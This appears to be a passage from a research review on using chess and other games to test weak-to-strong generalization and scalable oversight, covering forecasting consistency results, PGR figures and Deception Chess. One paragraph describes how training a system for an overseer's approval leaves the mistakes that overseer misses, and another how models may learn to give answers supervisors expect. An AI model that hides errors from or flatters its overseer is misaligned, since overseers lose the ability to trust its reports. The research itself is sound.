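Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Their forecaster, GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, contradicted itself on related questions. They trained a much smaller open model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a whole group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. The training rewarded consistency and accuracy on resolved questions. On about 1,600 later questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and consistency violations shrank by 82% to 90%.

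| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations of the rule that probabilities must add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest fully consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model revises the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation, but their accuracy rose only slightly or fell. When the trained model could not see the reasoning, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from the evidence behind the forecasts. The method also required gold labels, because the small model learned from real outcomes, which serve as the labels here as an engine's evaluations do in chess.

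### Which way the differences push

Games differ from open-ended tasks in several ways, and some of the differences make supervision look easier than it is.

A weak chess player sees the same board as the engine and is worse only at working out what follows, whereas someone overseeing a system that has read thousands of documents also lacks facts the system has. Chess results therefore probably overstate how well a weak overseer will do on open-ended tasks. Consistency checks are also more reliable when all the information is on the board, because a mirrored position is exactly the same problem, while two wordings of a question may describe slightly different events. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but say they may have missed some faulty ones, so a few violations outside chess may be errors in the test.

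Fixed rules make it easier for a method to learn what a good answer looks like. Lichess has millions of puzzles, so a filter or student can train on examples much like those in the test. The rules also let a program reject bad answers. *Generalization or Memorization?* reports that general language models made substantially more legal and more correct moves on chess puzzles when paired with a checking program. A program may be able to check parts of an open-ended task in the same way, as when a compiler rejects faulty code, but no program can check whether a policy proposal is sensible.

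Chess players share a single objective, winning, while people who rate chatbot answers often disagree about what makes an answer good. This disagreement may be one reason for the low PGR on reward modelling, and to that extent chess results are too optimistic about open-ended tasks. But a person supervising an AI system usually knows better than the system what they want, whereas a weak chess player knows very little about chess that a strong engine doesn't. Chess leaves out this advantage of human supervisors, so its results may be too pessimistic about tasks where it matters.

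A game also has a definite end, and an engine can play thousands in a day. The manager that learned which of two chess advisers to follow relied on this supply of game results. Forecasts can take years to resolve, and some legal decisions never produce a result that anyone can compare with the alternative. Methods that learn from outcomes therefore look more practical in chess than they would be elsewhere.

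Judging a chess position doesn't change its value, but publishing a forecast can change the outcome. A forecast that a bank will fail may come true because it causes customers to withdraw their money, while a forecast that the same bank will survive may also come true. Fluri and colleagues note that their consistency checks don't yet account for cases like this, in which more than one answer can be correct.

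Whether having a single best answer makes supervision harder depends on the method. Lichess chooses puzzles with only one good move, and exact scoring gives no credit for a nearly good one. A wrong label therefore teaches the student a wrong move, while an imperfect essay used as a training example may still be mostly good. Weak-to-strong training is probably harder on puzzles than on many open-ended tasks for this reason. But puzzles are easier for an overseer who checks answers. A beginner who couldn't find a forced checkmate can play it out and see that it works, but a reader may be unable to tell a sound policy from a bad one even after studying both.

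The most important difference is probably that chess engines have no incentive to mislead an overseer, so their mistakes don't depend on what the overseer can spot. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of such mistakes. Training a system to win this overseer's approval discourages the mistakes the overseer catches and leaves the rest. The system may make fewer mistakes overall, but the overseer will catch a much smaller share of those that remain. Experiments with ordinary engines can't show this effect, so they will overstate how well oversight works. Because engines don't try to mislead, Deception Chess used human advisers who lied, but its two games are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

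### Imitation and pretraining

Burns and colleagues describe two other ways their experiments differ from supervising a superhuman model. Both apply to the chess puzzles as well as the other tasks, and both could make the results too optimistic.

Future models may imitate human errors more easily than the student models in the experiments imitated their supervisors' errors. A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may learn to give the answer its supervisor expects. Larger students in the experiments copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, perhaps because one language model has trouble predicting another's mistakes.

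"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested what happens when the supervisor is easy to imitate by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every language question. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with direct training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Another test used supervisors that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. The student did much better than its supervisor when the mistakes were random, but hardly any better when it could predict them.

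This matches the results on chess models that learned from weak players' games. The Maia networks also show that people's chess mistakes are at least partly predictable. Weak-to-strong training could work less well with human supervisors if they are easier to imitate than small language models. Chess would be a good place to test this, because millions of games record the moves of weak players and an engine can mark the student's answers.

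The second difference is that the pretraining text already contained strong human answers, such as chess games by good players, and probably questions similar to those in the language tests. Abilities that a superhuman model develops through its own practice could be harder to bring out.

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalization in two image models that had been pretrained without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was right on 56.6% of images. Students trained on AlexNet's labels reached 60.7% and 64.2%. The same networks reached 63.7% and 74.9% when trained on gold labels, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 58% and 42%. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore occur without strong human answers in pretraining, at least for recognising everyday objects.

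Chess could provide a closer test than either experiment. Leela's networks learned without human games. An experimenter could train one of them on a new task, such as picking the better of two moves, using a weak player's labels, and then check its answers with a stronger engine or a tablebase.

### Arguments for and against games

The main argument for games is that they have had superhuman systems for years. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found few other fields in which to test superhuman models. That has started to change. Yuan and colleagues describe forecasting systems as competitive with expert humans, and resolved forecasts also provide gold labels. But forecasts resolve slowly, and each event happens only once, so a 70% forecast can't be marked right or wrong on its own. For small endgames, by contrast, a tablebase gives the exact answer immediately.

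Games also let researchers isolate one cause at a time. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares language models on familiar and unfamiliar chess positions, using an engine to judge their play. The models played decently in positions like those they had probably seen in training and much worse in others. The paper suggests that this may also be true outside chess. Even in chess, the comparison did not fully separate familiarity from difficulty, because unfamiliar positions also tend to be tactically harder. The paper acknowledges this and limits its conclusions mainly to calculation and applying rules, rather than broader strategy.

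Chess experiments also take fewer resources than experiments on other tasks, but only when machines play every part. Fluri and colleagues could test Leela on hundreds of thousands of positions. An experiment with human players and advisers needs thousands of hours, according to the estimate for Deception Chess, and using chess instead of another task saves little.

Some sceptics in online forums doubt that toy models of superhuman performance teach us much about AI, whatever the results. One reason is that nobody knows which kind of game the real world resembles. A chess game could be a series of about 30 small contests, in each of which the better player has a slight edge. A 300-point rating lead, which gives an expected score of 85% over a whole game, would then shrink to about 55 points per move, an expected score of 58%, and a player could hardly tell a good adviser from a weaker one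 by a few suggestions. Or a game could depend on one or two moments when somebody blunders, and then a single piece of advice could reveal almost everything about an adviser's skill.

Experiments can test which description fits chess better. The cheating study found that a single engine move at the right moment was worth about 115 rating points, which is closer to the second description. But this doesn't show which description fits writing software or running a company, so the sceptics' objection still applies to any attempt to carry a number over from chess to those tasks. The objection is weaker against tests of a particular method, because a method can fail in ways that don't depend on how individual moves combine to decide a game.

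Chess is more useful for supervision research than most other game environments because language models can already play it to some extent, and there is a huge record of human games and puzzles with difficulty ratings. It also has drawbacks. Researchers who train game-playing programs can choose environments that take less compute or are cleaner, harder or exactly solved. Go allows finer handicaps than chess, where removing even one piece changes the game a great deal. A chess engine that starts without its queen also faces positions unlike those it trained on, so its results understate how well a program built for such games would do. Limiting the engine's search is therefore a better way to create a gap between supervisor and student than removing pieces.

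Games are most useful for refuting general claims. KataGo's losses to programs that people beat easily show that a system with excellent average results can still have serious weaknesses. A single forced win that an engine scores as lost in both versions of a position would show that an engine can pass consistency checks and still be wrong.

A method that fails on chess can still have some success elsewhere, even though most of the differences above make supervision easier in games. Burns and colleagues found that direct training with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap on chess but more than 20% of it on language tasks. A failure or success in chess is evidence about a method elsewhere only if the cause of that result is also present there. For example, bootstrapping did well on chess because PGR fell there as the gap between supervisor and student widened,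 a pattern that the other two settings lack.
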